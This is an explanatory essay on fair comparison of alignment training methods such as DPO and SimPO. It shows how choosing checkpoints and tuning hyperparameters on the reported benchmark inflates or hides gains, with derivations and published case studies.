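# Fair baseline comparison in alignment research: choosing checkpoints and setting shared hyperparameters

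## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Much alignment research aims to find better ways to train language models on judgements of their answers, so that they become more helpful, honest or harmless. Researchers who propose a new training method usually support it by comparing a model trained with it to a baseline, scoring both on the same benchmark. The baseline is either a model trained with an existing method or the model before any such training. Whether the comparison is fair depends on decisions that papers often describe in only a line or two of an appendix.

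Take an invented case. A paper reports that its new method wins 33% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, against 30% for the baseline. Before believing in the 3 percentage points (pp), a reader needs to know:

- which opponent the two models faced, and who judged the answers;
- which saved copy of each model produced the score, and on what examples the researchers picked that copy;
- what settings each method trained with, and how many settings the researchers tried for each;
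- how often they repeated the training, and how far the repeats disagreed;
- what each method cost to tune and run.

### The win rate

The usual benchmark for such claims is AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (June 2026) still relies on it for its main results, comparing its method with three earlier ones. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the model under test answers each prompt, GPT-4 supplies a rival answer, and another language model, the judge, gives the probability that it prefers the first answer to the second. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, so a gain of 3 points is equivalent to about 24 prompts changing from a certain loss to a certain win. The new method and the baseline are each compared with GPT-4 rather than with each other, and the 3 points are the difference between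 their win rates.

Judges of this kind tend to favour long answers, so most papers also give a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for length. The correction can greatly change the gap between two methods. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with their own method and with an older one, DPO. The raw win rates were 34.8% for SimPO and 24.9% for DPO, a gap of 9.9 pp. The length-controlled rates were 32.1% and 26.8%, a gap of 5.3 pp.

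The benchmark's name also doesn't specify the opponent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the same 805 prompts, but its opponent is the model before preference training, and its judge is Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A model that learned nothing from preference training would score about 50% in this set-up, because it would be compared with itself. Meng and colleagues' starting models, before preference training, scored between 6.2% and 26.0% against GPT-4 Turbo.

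### From preferences to a trained model

These methods train on preference pairs. Each has a prompt $x$ and two responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Either people or a model can choose the preferred response. For some runs, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as the pair.

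The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, define a policy as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses; $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Training usually starts from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which has already learned to imitate good example answers. A frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is used to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

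A reward model is a separate network that assigns a single number, $r(x,y)$, to a prompt $x$ and response $y$. Researchers fit it to preference pairs, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a response with reward $r_1$ is preferred to one with reward $r_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Under this assumption, two responses with equal rewards are each preferred 50% of the time, and a response with a reward 1 higher than the other's is preferred about 73% of the time.

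With these parts in place, one can write down what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tries to achieve:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's responses to prompts from the dataset $D$. The second is a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and at 5 nats a typical response from the policy is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The KL coefficient β sets the size of the penalty per nat. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues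 (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy collapses onto a few high-scoring answers.

Their own method, DPO, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy:

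$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But the Bradley–Terry probability needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a researcher can minimise directly on preference pairs. With $h(y)=\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio of a response, the loss is:

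$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The log-ratio $h(y_w)$ measures how much more probable the preferred response has become since training began, and $h(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected one. β scales the difference between them, and the logistic function turns the result into a probability. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then raises $h(y_w)$ to 4 and lowers $h(y_l)$ to −6, with β at 0.1, the scaled difference is 1 and the loss on that pair drops to 0.31.

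Five other methods come up repeatedly in the comparisons below.

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for the RLHF objective: it updates the policy on its own freshly written responses, with the help of a value network that predicts how much reward to expect.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the value network and, as Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, explain, estimates the expected reward from a group of responses to the same prompt.
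- IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target.
- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) needs no pairs and learns from single responses with a label of good or bad.
- SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and demands that the preferred response lead by a set margin, γ.

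Most of these losses contain a β, though its job varies: in SimPO, which has no reference model, β only scales the preference signal.

### Runs, settings and sets of examples

Researchers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and each has its own score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization* has a checkpoint for every epoch (one full pass through the training data), while Rafailov and colleagues scored their policies every 100 steps in one experiment. A results table usually gives one number per method, so researchers have to choose which checkpoint's score to report.

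Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers fix before a run, such as the learning rate (how large a step each update takes), the number of epochs, the batch size, and β. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reviews several preference losses, finds hyperparameters in all of them, and calls tuning unavoidable and often expensive. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Unlike with hyperparameters, researchers don't expect one seed to be better than another. They vary it to see how much of a result is luck. Kim and colleagues, for instance, measure how well a reward signal predicts correct steps and average the results over seeds 42, 43, and 44.

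The examples are divided into three sets by use. The policy learns from the training set, the selection set is used to choose a checkpoint or a hyperparameter value, and the published score is computed on the reporting set. Many papers call the last two the validation and test splits. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps them separate, choosing learning rates, values of β and checkpoints by average reward on a validation split and reporting the reward on a test split. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) sets aside 25% of each data source for choosing checkpoints. It chooses mainly by the share of those examples on which the update moved the preferred response up relative to the rejected one, without using a judge or a chat benchmark. If the same set is used for selection and reporting, the published score contains selection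 bias, the part of a chosen model's score that would disappear on new examples.

### Three claims in one table

"Our method scores 33%, the baseline 30%" can describe at least three different comparisons, and each can give a different result. This table uses invented numbers to show how.

| How the researchers treat both methods | New method | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, no tuning | 33% | 30% | +3 pp |
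| Tuning until further search stops helping | 34% | 35% | −1 pp |
| 100 GPU-hours each, tuning included | 34% | 32% | +2 pp |

In this example the baseline is the better method, but it outperforms the other method only after long tuning. A paper that reported only the top row would be accurate about default settings, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the other method is better in general.

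The claim about default settings concerns a user who applies a method without tuning it. To test it, researchers fix each method's settings in advance. They also fix the checkpoint rule (the last checkpoint, say, or the one after a single epoch), because trying ten checkpoints and keeping the best is a form of tuning. Rafailov and colleagues came close to such a claim when they wrote that DPO matched or beat existing methods "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". In older work on machine learning in general, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020), in *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, call the performance lost by staying at a default the tuning risk. *Tunability* (2018) measures the same gap as the gain from tuning over the default. In the invented table, the gap is 1 pp for the new method and 5 pp for the baseline. Default settings may themselves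 have been tuned. *Tunability* treats finding good defaults as a separate piece of analysis, and the default of a brand-new method is whatever its inventors settled on, perhaps after a long search on the same benchmark they report.

Identical settings are not the same as default settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, holds the model family, data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule fixed and varies the loss function. This tests the effect of swapping one loss for another within a given recipe, which is worth knowing, but the recipe need not be one that the inventors of any of the methods would recommend.

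To claim that a method is better at its best, researchers have to search each method's hyperparameters separately, and widely enough that more searching would change little. They also have to choose each method's best checkpoint separately, because two methods may peak at different points in training and stopping both at the same step would then cut one short. They must make all these choices on a selection set. Meng and colleagues make this kind of claim. They warn that earlier work may have underestimated how much careful tuning matters and so reported weak baselines, and they searched learning rates and method-specific settings for every method in their main comparison.

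An equal-search comparison gives every method the same amount of hyperparameter search, but doesn't require finding the best settings for each. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026), which does not study language models, gives each method 50 trial runs: 25 with random settings, then 25 with settings that an optimiser proposes to lower validation loss. By that standard, the search in *SimPO* was uneven. A full grid over the values it lists would take 12 runs for DPO (four learning rates, three values of β) and 48 for SimPO (four learning rates, two values of β, six margins).

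Cost can be measured by run time as well as by number of runs. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's run time is about 20% shorter than that of an ordinary DPO implementation, so four DPO runs take about as long as five SimPO runs. The comparison also depends on the implementation, and they acknowledge that a DPO implementation that handled the reference model separately could match SimPO's memory use. Saving and judging checkpoints also costs money, so in an equal-cost comparison, the budget for a method that needs 20 judged checkpoints to find its peak must include that expense.

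### The two choices at issue

Choosing checkpoints by their scores on the same benchmark that appears in the results table can bias the comparison between a new method and its baseline. If researchers choose the new method's checkpoint this way but use the baseline's last checkpoint, the gap grows. If they choose both this way, the gap can still grow or shrink, because the method with more checkpoints, or with scores that vary more between them, has more chances of getting a high score by luck. For example, comparing a baseline with 20 checkpoints to a new method with 3 could hide a real improvement.

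The other choice is to give every method the same hyperparameters, above all the same β. Researchers do this for convenience, and because any remaining difference then seems to come from the method. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) fixed β at 0.1 for all three methods while searching for a learning rate. But reinforcement-learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings, as Patterson, Neumann and colleagues stress in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A shared value may therefore suit one method and handicap another, which inflates the reported gain if it favors the new method and shrinks or erases the gain if it favors the baseline. Sometimes the values worth trying for two methods don't overlap. When Meng and colleagues searched for a good β, they tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, and 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO.

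## How choosing a checkpoint by the reported benchmark inflates a gain

When a researcher scores ten checkpoints from a training run on a benchmark and reports the highest score, that score will on average overstate the true quality of the checkpoint that got it. How much it overstates quality depends on the number of prompts, the number of checkpoints, and how similar the checkpoints' answers are.

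True quality here means the win rate a checkpoint would have on an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between which candidate looked best on the examples used in a search and what score to expect on fresh examples if someone reran the whole procedure, including the search. These two questions have the same answer if researchers fix the model before looking at any scores, but different answers once they choose by score. Zhang and colleagues call this gap the winner's curse. A reader deciding whether to adopt a method wants to know the score to expect on fresh examples.

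### The size of the bias

Suppose that a run has $K$ checkpoints and that all of them are equally good, with a true win rate of $q$. The score of checkpoint $k$ is then

$$S_k = q + s\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here $s$ is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the truth on a benchmark of limited size. The other factor, $\varepsilon_k$, is luck, and it follows a standard normal distribution. Any single score is right on average, because luck averages zero. But the highest score goes to the luckiest checkpoint, and its average is

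$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k S_k\big] = q + s\,m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Its value is 0 for one draw, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. After that it grows slowly, and even 10,000 draws only bring it to about 3.9.

Independence is too pessimistic an assumption for checkpoints. They all answer the same prompts, and checkpoints from one run tend to answer them in similar ways. If the benchmark happens to contain many prompts that suit the model, all ten scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't help any one checkpoint beat the others. When every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$, each error splits into two parts:

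$$\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\rho}\;C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;U_k$$

$C$ is the luck that all the checkpoints share, and $U_k$ is the luck of checkpoint $k$ alone. Whichever checkpoint wins, $C$ is the same, and it averages zero. Only the $U_k$ can inflate the maximum, so

$$\text{selection bias} = s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\,m_K$$

A researcher can estimate $\rho$ from the correlation between two checkpoints' per-prompt scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, prove a more general result for leaderboards, where the correlation can differ between pairs of models. When several models tie for the lead, the winner's bias is the expected maximum of their correlated errors divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of tasks, plus terms that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$.

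AlpacaEval 2 has $N = 805$ prompts. At a true win rate of 30%, counting each prompt as a win or a loss, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 805}$, or 1.6 pp. The judge gives probabilities, so the actual standard error is at most this large. If the errors were independent, choosing the best of ten checkpoints would inflate the reported win rate by 1.6 × 1.54, or about 2.5 pp, on average. At an illustrative correlation of 0.7, the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is 0.55 and the bias drops to about 1.4 pp, so a model with a true win rate of 30% would be reported at 31.4% on average.

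| Checkpoints to choose from | 805 prompts, independent errors | 805 prompts, ρ = 0.7 | 30 problems, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.37 pp | 0.75 pp | 3.9 pp |
| 10 | 2.49 pp | 1.36 pp | 7.1 pp |
| 20 | 3.02 pp | 1.65 pp | 8.6 pp |

Real checkpoints usually differ in quality, and the more they differ, the smaller the bias. Let $v = s\sqrt{1-\rho}$ be the part of the noise that differs between checkpoints, about 0.9 pp in the example, and suppose that the checkpoints' true win rates are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $t$. The best score then exceeds the run's average quality by $m_K\sqrt{t^2+v^2}$, and luck accounts for a share $v^2/(t^2+v^2)$ of that lead. If $t$ is also 0.9 pp, the best of ten checkpoints leads by about 1.9 pp, and half of that lead is real. If $t$ is 2 pp, the lead is 3.4 pp, and only about 0.6 pp of it is luck.

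These are averages over many selections, so a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines programs that repeatedly propose new instructions for a model and choose between them by their scores on a few test items. Across nine settings and selection sets of 16 to 128 items, a prediction of the ratio of true to measured advantage was off by 0.10 on average, but it was much less precise for a single winner.

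### Selecting on one side or on both

Choosing the baseline's checkpoint in the same way cancels the bias only if the bias is the same size for both methods. The next table shows the average gap a paper would report in the same example (805 prompts, a win rate near 30%, a correlation of 0.7, and checkpoints of equal quality within each run).

| Scores in the results table | Reported gap if the methods are equally good | Reported gap if the new method is truly 1 pp better |
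|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint of each | 0 | +1.0 pp |
| Best of ten for the new method, last for the baseline | +1.4 pp | +2.4 pp |
| Best of ten for the new method, best of three for the baseline | +0.6 pp | +1.6 pp |
| Last for the new method, best of ten for the baseline | −1.4 pp | −0.4 pp |

If researchers report the best of ten checkpoints for a new method and the best of three for the baseline, the new method still gains 0.6 pp solely from having more checkpoints to choose from. They may create this imbalance without intending to mislead, for example by saving checkpoints often for the new method so they can watch it train, but running the baseline from a script that saves only once per epoch.

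The bias from choosing the best checkpoint may not cancel even when both methods have the same number of checkpoints. Suppose that both have ten, but the new method changes the model faster, so that its checkpoints' errors correlate at 0.5 and the baseline's at 0.9. The biases are then about 1.8 pp and 0.8 pp, and the new method gains 1 pp from being less stable. The bias also depends on the win rate, because the standard error on 805 prompts is 1.1 pp at a win rate of 10% and 1.8 pp at 50%. Choosing the best checkpoint therefore inflates the score of a very weak baseline less than that of a new method that wins half its comparisons.

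The last row shows how selection can hide an improvement. Researchers who copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper may be copying the score of the best of ten checkpoints, chosen on the same benchmark. If they then report the last checkpoint of their own run, a method that is truly 1 pp better looks 0.4 pp worse.

Training with more seeds doesn't remove the inflation. If researchers use the reported benchmark to choose each seed's best checkpoint, each seed's score is about 1.4 percentage points too high, and so is the average. The average varies less than a single seed's score, which makes the inflated number look more trustworthy. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct the inflation either, because it is centred on the inflated score.

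### Small tests

Many tests of mathematical reasoning are far smaller than AlpacaEval 2. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, has 30 problems a year. At a true accuracy of 30%, the standard error on 30 problems is 8.4 pp. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints adds about 7 pp to the score at a correlation of 0.7, or roughly two problems. Comparing the best of ten checkpoints with the best of three produces a false gain of about 3.2 pp, or one problem. These estimates use a normal approximation, which is rough because a score on 30 problems moves in steps of 3.3 pp, but the order of magnitude is right.

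Researchers often have the model answer each problem many times and average the results, which removes the effect of chance in sampling answers. The score still depends on which 30 problems the examiners set, and a checkpoint that happens to suit those problems will keep its lead however many answers are averaged.

The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. Xu and colleagues use their formula to show that a benchmark needs at least about $(\delta/\epsilon)^2$ tasks to keep the bias below a limit $\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the expected maximum of the correlated errors for a single task. In the AlpacaEval 2 example, cutting the bias from 1.4 pp to 0.5 pp would take around 6,000 prompts.

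Subtracting the expected bias from a published score does not reliably correct it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tests a similar correction, which shrinks each reported gain towards zero. With 16 selection items, it largely removed the bias on average, but errors in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The correction removed too much on one dataset, where the first changes to the instructions had brought large real gains, and too little on two others. A reader who sees only a paper's final number cannot apply the correction, because it requires knowing how many candidates there were and how much they differed.

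### A measurement with split test sets

The derivation gives the expected size of the bias under simple assumptions. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured it on real training runs. They used 75 completed supervised fine-tuning runs covering 24 configurations. Each configuration combined a model, a task and training settings, and was usually repeated with three seeds. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics and commonsense questions. Each run had a checkpoint for every 25 training steps plus the last one, about 14 on average. In the median run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

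To separate real differences from luck, they divided the test items for each run into two halves and did the following:

1. They found the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half.
2. They compared it with the run's last checkpoint on that same half.
3. They compared the same two checkpoints on the other half, which had played no part in the choice.
4. They swapped the halves, and repeated everything for 200 different splits.

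Nearly all of the chosen checkpoint's apparent advantage over the last one disappeared on new questions. On the half of the questions used for choosing, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 pp (95% interval 0.92 to 1.80). On the other half, the margin was 0.05 pp (−0.22 to 0.34). The difference, 1.29 pp (1.01 to 1.59), is the part of the gain that came from choosing and scoring on the same questions.

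A further comparison supports the same conclusion. On the full test set, the best checkpoint beat the last by 0.97 pp. If that lead were pure luck, halving the number of items should multiply it by $\sqrt{2}$ and give 1.37 pp, close to the 1.33 pp that Chang and colleagues found. Their 1.29 pp is also close to the 1.4 pp in the AlpacaEval 2 example, but their test sizes (halves of 250 to 2,000 items), accuracies and numbers of checkpoints were different, so the match suggests only that the formula gives a sensible magnitude.

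They also tried choosing without the correct answers, by keeping the checkpoint whose answers most often matched the majority answer among all the run's checkpoints. That checkpoint gained 0.28 pp on the half used for choosing and lost 0.03 pp on the other. The bias was much smaller but not zero, because this rule still picks a checkpoint that suits the questions used for choosing.

The study covers supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. It scores answers as right or wrong without a judge, and the model always picks the most probable next token, so sampling adds no noise. In preference training, a noisy judge would make luck account for more of the chosen checkpoint's lead. But a policy that over-optimises its reward gets worse late in training, so an earlier checkpoint may really be better than the last, and luck would then account for less of the lead. The interval on the unused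 half is also consistent with a real gain of up to about 0.3 pp, although choosing on separate validation data gave no clear improvement over the last checkpoint either.

### Cases in published work

Metric learning, a branch of computer vision, trains a network to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) reviewed four years of the field's literature and found that most papers had no selection set. Researchers checked accuracy on the test set at regular intervals during training and reported the best value, and they also tuned hyperparameters on the test set. With these practices, many papers reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006.

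Musgrave and colleagues then trained 14 methods on the same network, chose hyperparameters and checkpoints by cross-validation on the training classes, and averaged ten runs of each method. They measured accuracy as the share of images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss came first at 68.1%. It reached 81.8% on cars, against 85.5% for the best newer method, and 73.1% on products from online shops, against 76.2%. The best newer method therefore led by 3 to 4 points on two of the three datasets, which is far less than a doubling.

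This study cannot establish how much of the lost progress came from checkpoint selection, because the original papers had other faults as well. Some compared a new method on a strong network with old methods on a weak one. Before any metric learning, the stronger network already scored 48.7% on the birds and the weaker one 41.1%. Many also cited low scores for the contrastive loss that came from a poor implementation. A bias of a point or two from choosing checkpoints may have been minor compared with these errors.

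An example closer to alignment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones to test whether a model can learn more than its supervisor knows. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is 0% if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 100% if it matches a strong model trained on correct labels. When the supervisor was much weaker than the strong model, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single epoch, as it began to copy the supervisor's errors.

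The researchers calculated how much they would gain by stopping each run when its accuracy on the correct test labels peaked. Compared with stopping at the end of training, this raised the gap recovered by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling and by 15 on language-understanding tasks. On the language-understanding tasks, it also recovered 10 points more than using the weak labels, which a real user would have, to decide when to stop. The researchers call stopping at the peak cheating and not a valid method, and add that their best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations are noisy. Part of the gain is real, since the models did get worse late in training, but we can't tell how large that part is without a split like the one Chang and colleagues used.

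The same experiments show how choosing checkpoints by test labels can shrink a new method's lead. The researchers compare plain fine-tuning with a method that adds a loss term rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, choosing by the correct labels rather than the weak ones raised the share of the performance gap recovered by 15 percentage points for plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 for the new method. Selecting both this way would have made the new method's advantage look about 10 points smaller, mainly because plain fine-tuning falls further from its peak during training.

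The third case concerns whole models. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to get each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could privately test several unreleased variants and publish only one score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

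To see what such testing can achieve, they submitted two copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Their uncertainty intervals, about 20 points either way, overlap. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. The 17-point difference is therefore unremarkable, and it shows how easily luck can move a model several places. By the same formula, the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would be more than 20 points above its true rating. The errors would be close to independent because different users vote on each variant.

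Companies can also gain from real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. They also simulated submitting more variants but report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. If a published model's rating came only from votes cast after release, the gain from luck would disappear, but the gain from picking a truly better variant would remain.

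### Does reusing a test set do much harm?

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested whether years of reusing the same public test sets had inflated reported accuracy. The researchers built new test sets for the image-classification benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. But the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the later improvements had come mostly from fitting models to the old test, they should have shrunk on the new images. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was an unlikely cause of the drop.

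*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared two sets of scores from 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and the organisers use another part only once, for the final ranking. The comparison showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), by contrast, describes the visible leaderboard as easy to overfit and points to competitions where the two scores differed widely. But the examples with the widest differences were chosen because the gap was large, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

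This evidence is good, and it rules out the claim that every reused benchmark is worthless. It also matches what the formula predicts for large tests. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so the standard error at 75% accuracy is about 0.2 pp. Even the best of 1,000 equally good classifiers would gain only about 0.3 pp from luck at a correlation of 0.7. That is negligible compared with the many points by which image classifiers improved over the years.

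On 805 prompts, the standard error is about eight times as large as on ImageNet, and a claimed gain of 3 points is small. The stable ranking of image classifiers is also weak evidence that checkpoint rankings are stable, because those classifiers differed widely in accuracy, whereas neighbouring checkpoints of one run may differ by less than a point. A bias of 1.4 pp can reverse the order of two methods that are 1 point apart, though not of two models that are 20 points apart.

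The bias matters at this scale on language-model leaderboards. Xu and colleagues studied 14 benchmarks, including judge-scored ones such as AlpacaEval 2. They estimate that the leading score is too high by 0.09 to 3.86 pp, and by more than 1 pp on seven of the benchmarks. They also ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, as Chang and colleagues did with checkpoints. The leader's score was off by 2.38 pp on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73 pp. On SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 software tasks, they estimate an inflation of 0.9 pp, which is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025.

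Small tests also become unreliable sooner when people keep adjusting their models to the results. *The Ladder* (2015) explains that much of the standard theory of error estimates fails once new submissions depend on the scores of earlier ones. It proposes a leaderboard design to address this, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) identifies a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private test tasks. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. An alignment research team that adjusts its loss function after every look at its AlpacaEval 2 results faces a similar risk. The $K$ in the formula should then include the versions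 the team abandoned and the hyperparameter values it tried on the same prompts, even though readers see few of them.

Judges add a problem that the image benchmarks didn't have. The label "dog" on a photograph of a dog stays correct however many classifiers researchers compare on it, but a judge that gives higher scores to long answers will do so on every prompt. If one checkpoint writes longer answers than its neighbours but no better ones, choosing by the judge's score selects that checkpoint, and its lead will persist on fresh prompts as long as the same judge scores them. Splitting the prompts into halves can't detect the error, because the judge has the same bias on both, and length control corrects only for length. To find out whether the chosen checkpoint is really better, researchers need a different judge or human raters.

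## Choosing a checkpoint without touching the reported benchmark

Researchers can avoid selection bias in a published score by choosing the checkpoint without using the examples on which that score is computed. They can use the last checkpoint, the one at a step fixed in advance, or the one with the lowest validation loss, the highest reward, or the highest score on a separate selection set. They can also average the weights of several checkpoints. These rules differ in the resources they require and in how often they select a poor checkpoint. A rule that selects good checkpoints for one method and poor ones for another makes the comparison unfair, even without selection bias.

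### The last checkpoint and the fixed step

Keeping the last checkpoint takes no extra evaluation, and nobody can adjust the choice after seeing the scores. But the result depends on when the run stops. An over-optimised policy may be past its peak by then, and a method that is still improving won't have reached its best score. The length of the run is also a choice, so a team that trains for one, two and three epochs and reports whichever does best on AlpacaEval 2 is selecting among three models on the reported benchmark.

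Stopping at a fixed step, say after one epoch, takes just as little work and saves the compute that later steps would have used. Researchers usually take the step from an earlier paper or a pilot run, so it may suit the method used there better than the others. Many learning-rate schedules lower the rate steadily towards zero, so the last few checkpoints are nearly the same model. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run differs from the final checkpoint of a shorter run, because its learning rate was still high.

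### Validation loss

Validation loss is the training loss computed on held-out examples. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the average negative log-probability per token of the example answers. It takes little compute because the model scores existing answers instead of generating new ones. But checkpoints with the same validation loss may generate answers of different quality.

Chang and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance, using 60 of their mathematical fine-tuning runs in 19 configurations. They used each rule to choose a checkpoint from validation questions only, then compared that checkpoint with the run's last one on separate test questions. "Generated accuracy" is the share of validation questions that a checkpoint answers correctly in its own words, and "agreement" is the majority-answer rule described above.

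| Rule | 32 validation examples | 128 | All (305–313) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | −0.75 pp | −0.72 pp | −0.70 pp |
| Highest generated accuracy | −0.31 pp | −0.17 pp | +0.01 pp |
| Highest agreement | −0.14 pp | 0.00 pp | +0.15 pp |

*Test accuracy of the chosen checkpoint minus that of the last checkpoint.*

With all the validation examples, choosing by generated accuracy beat choosing by loss by 0.71 pp (95% interval 0.25 to 1.22), but beat taking the last checkpoint by only 0.01 pp (−0.33 to +0.35). Choosing by loss did worse than taking the last checkpoint, so beating it is little evidence that selection is worth doing. An average gain over the last checkpoint of more than about a third of a point is unlikely in these runs, though a smaller gain is still possible.

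The table also shows that the two rules fail for different reasons. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) split the error of a selection criterion into bias and variance, and argue that low variance matters at least as much as low bias. Generated accuracy on 32 questions has high variance, so using more questions helps. Selection by loss hardly improves with ten times as many examples, so its main problem must be bias, meaning that it consistently favours the wrong checkpoints.

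Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 new commonsense runs, using a protocol they had fixed before training. With 1,024 validation questions, choosing checkpoints by generated accuracy scored 1.05 pp higher than choosing them by loss, but only 0.09 pp higher than using the last checkpoint (−0.06 to +0.22). A third test used 12 existing runs and 1,024 new validation questions in school mathematics. Choosing by generated accuracy scored 0.35 pp higher than using the last checkpoint, but the interval was too wide to establish a gain (−0.36 to +1.34), and the advantage over loss was also uncertain.

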